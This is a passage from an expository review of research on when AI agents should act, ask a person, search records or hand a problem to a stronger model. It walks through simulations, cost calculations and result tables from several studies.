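One test of this idea used a simulated business that orders stock on Mondays and Thursdays. A cheap supplier takes orders only on Monday. By Thursday the business has a better forecast of demand, but only an expensive supplier still takes orders. All orders arrive the following Monday, and the expensive supplier charges the same on both days, so the business loses nothing by waiting until Thursday to order from it.

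The researchers trained programs to place the orders by trial and error. Some could use either supplier on Monday, while others could not use the expensive one until Thursday. The programs that had to wait scored 132.5 points higher on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 56.6 to 213.0.

Next, the researchers made waiting costly by adding a surcharge to each unit that the business ordered from the expensive supplier on Thursday. They also reduced how much the cheap supplier could deliver. They calculated that the business can always wait until Thursday to order from the expensive supplier if the surcharge is below about 0.54, but should sometimes order early if it is higher.

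To check this, they compared programs that could never order early from the expensive supplier with programs that could when the calculated limits allowed it. The second group did slightly worse at surcharges of 0 and 0.5 but better at 1, and its lead grew to about 22 points at a surcharge of 3. The switch came where the theory predicts, although the experiment only places it between 0.5 and 1.

Some of the benefit has little to do with timing. At a surcharge of 1, a business that always chose perfectly would do slightly worse if it never ordered early from the expensive supplier. Yet programs trained under that restriction scored about 210 points more than unrestricted programs, probably because they had fewer actions to learn about.

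A second test, on moving money between five accounts, gave a similar result. Even a program that picked its transfers at random did better when it had to postpone those that would still be available later. A conventional optimizer, which planned ahead from the forecasts, made the same transfers with or without the restriction and did best. Putting expiring actions first may therefore help most when an agent is bad at planning. None of these programs was a language model, so the tests don't show whether the same restriction would help one.

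### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask the person is a separate decision. The rule in *Value of Information* is to ask only when a question is worth its cost, which requires estimating what each question would add. Dong and colleagues have a language model assign probabilities to the things the person might want and write a few possible questions. For each question, the model predicts the answers and how each would change the probabilities. The question's value is the expected payoff of the best action after the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. The agent repeats the calculation after each answer.

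The main test combined two guessing games. In one, the agent identified an animal from a list of 100 and earned 1 point if it was right. In the other, it diagnosed a patient from a list of 15 diseases and earned 10 points if it was right. Suppose asking a question deducts 0.05 points and would raise the chance of a correct guess by one percentage point. In the diagnosis game, that increase raises the expected score by 0.1 points, so the agent should ask. In the animal game, it adds only 0.01 points, so the agent should guess.

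Under the other methods in the test, the model asked a fixed number of questions, stopped at a fixed level of confidence, or decided without a formula when to stop. The researchers tried several settings of each. The next table compares the new method with the best of these for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a combined score for ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Cost of a question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
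|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

The new method did better at the three lowest costs, even though the researchers had picked the best setting of the alternatives separately for each cost. A developer would not normally know the best setting in advance.

At a cost of 0.20, the new method did worse than the best alternative, which was to ask nothing. The method asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, so with correct estimates of that benefit it could not have done worse on average. Unless the result was bad luck, Gemini's estimates of how much its questions would help must have been too high. Dong and colleagues write that their method adapts to very high costs by stopping early, but this result suggests that it doesn't stop early enough.

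The models also responded differently to cost. When the cost per question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini cut its average number of questions in the animal game from 8.5 to 4.2, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cut its average only from 11.8 to 11.5.

In a test on choosing flights, the new method did better than the alternatives with both models, which are from 2025. When the agents shopped online from vague requests, it did about as well as the best alternative. The researchers found the models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where mistakes carried ten times the penalty.

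### Searching before asking

In these tests, an agent could learn more only by asking the person, but in Wang and colleagues' model it can search old records first. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so the next search's chance of success falls to 21 percent after one failure, 14 after two, 8 after three, 4 after four and 2 after five.

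If the agent has already sent its question and is waiting for a reply, finding the answer itself would save 1 unit of the person's effort and an average delay of 2 units in the example from the earlier section. Each search takes 0.1 units. Another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3 percent, so the agent should stop after five failures.

The cost of interrupting her doesn't affect this limit, because the agent has already interrupted her. It does affect how long the agent should search before asking. If an interruption costs 60 units, the agent should send the question only after six failed searches, one more than it would make with a question already pending.

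Letting the agent withdraw a question also affects when it should ask. An agent with a good chance of finding the answer would search first if asking meant giving up the search, but it loses less by asking early if it can withdraw the question. In one of the paper's examples, this reduces the total expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent.

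When several agents rely on one person for answers, adding another agent can change the order in which she should answer them. Suppose agent A's task is urgent, but it has a 75 percent chance of finding its own answer. Agent B's task is less urgent, and it has only a 10 percent chance of finding its own. With just these two, answering A first is slightly better. If agent C joins with a question only she can answer, she should start with B, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave her free to help C.

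Calculating the best order for many agents would take too long, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the best plans for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four agents, the resulting plans cost on average 0.07 percent more than the best possible plan. Planning for each agent as if the others didn't exist cost 1.24 percent more, always asking cost 31 percent more, and asking only after one failed search cost 43 percent more.

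They also ran a small test in which language models chose suppliers for simulated purchases and a script stood in for the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, planning for agents in pairs saved an average of 11 percent compared with planning for each agent alone. That average comes from ten cases with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The test also doesn't show whether models ask at the right time on their own, because the researchers used formulas to decide when to ask.

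### Waiting when beliefs are not expected to change

An agent can also ask a stronger model for help. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a cheap model that can hand a problem to a more expensive one while still writing its answer. At each step, the agent uses the cheap model's output to update its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be right.

If the agent uses its evidence correctly, it can't expect this probability to rise or fall, because its current estimate should already include any change it could predict. Waiting can still help. The widget investor gained by waiting even though next year's expected price was the same as this year's.

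In Shaikh's simulation, a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and handing a problem from the cheap model to the stronger one carries a loss of 0.15. The stronger model is wrong 10 percent of the time, so handing over has an expected loss of 0.25. If the cheap model has a 60 percent chance of being right and must choose now, it should hand over, because answering has an expected loss of 0.40. But suppose the next piece of evidence is equally likely to move that probability to 90 or 30 percent. The cheap model should then answer at 90 percent, for an expected loss of 0.10, and hand over at 30 percent, for an expected loss of 0.25. The average is 0.175, which is 0.075 less than handing over now, so the evidence is worth 0.075 even though the expected probability is still 60 percent.

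Shaikh compares the best stopping rule with a short-sighted one. The short-sighted rule leaves out the possibility of handing over later, so the only options are handing over now or finishing the answer alone. The results are for 40,000 simulated problems of up to 40 steps, and the penalties include 1 for every wrong answer.

| Rule | Correct answers | Problems handed over | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
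| Never hand over | 60.1% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Short-sighted rule | 93.4% | 68% | 0.20 |
| Best stopping rule | 96.0% | 40% | 0.15 |

The short-sighted rule hands over 62 percent of the problems at the first step. It requires an 83 percent chance of success to continue, and the cheap model starts with only 60 percent. Early on, the best rule hands over only if the chance of success is below about 2 percent, because another step costs 0.002 and provides more evidence. At the last step, when no more evidence can arrive, this threshold rises to 75 percent.

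Waiting helps here only because the penalty for each step is so small. If it were ten times larger, the best rule would hand over almost every problem during the first 20 steps. Shaikh also warns against drawing conclusions from the fact that two of the rules beat the stronger model. The simulation assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on easy and hard problems, so not sending it the easy ones raises the overall score.

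Accurate probabilities matter more in this model than a clever stopping rule. Shaikh changed the simulation so that 30 percent of the problems the cheap model would get wrong looked like ones it would get right. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the agent handed over fewer problems, because it was confident about many of its mistakes.

Shaikh also tested handing over from a real code-writing model to one several times larger. At the same cost, handing over partway through an answer gave better results than letting the smaller model finish before deciding. This test used the same threshold at every step, so it supports handing over early but doesn't test the simulation's rule of waiting longer.
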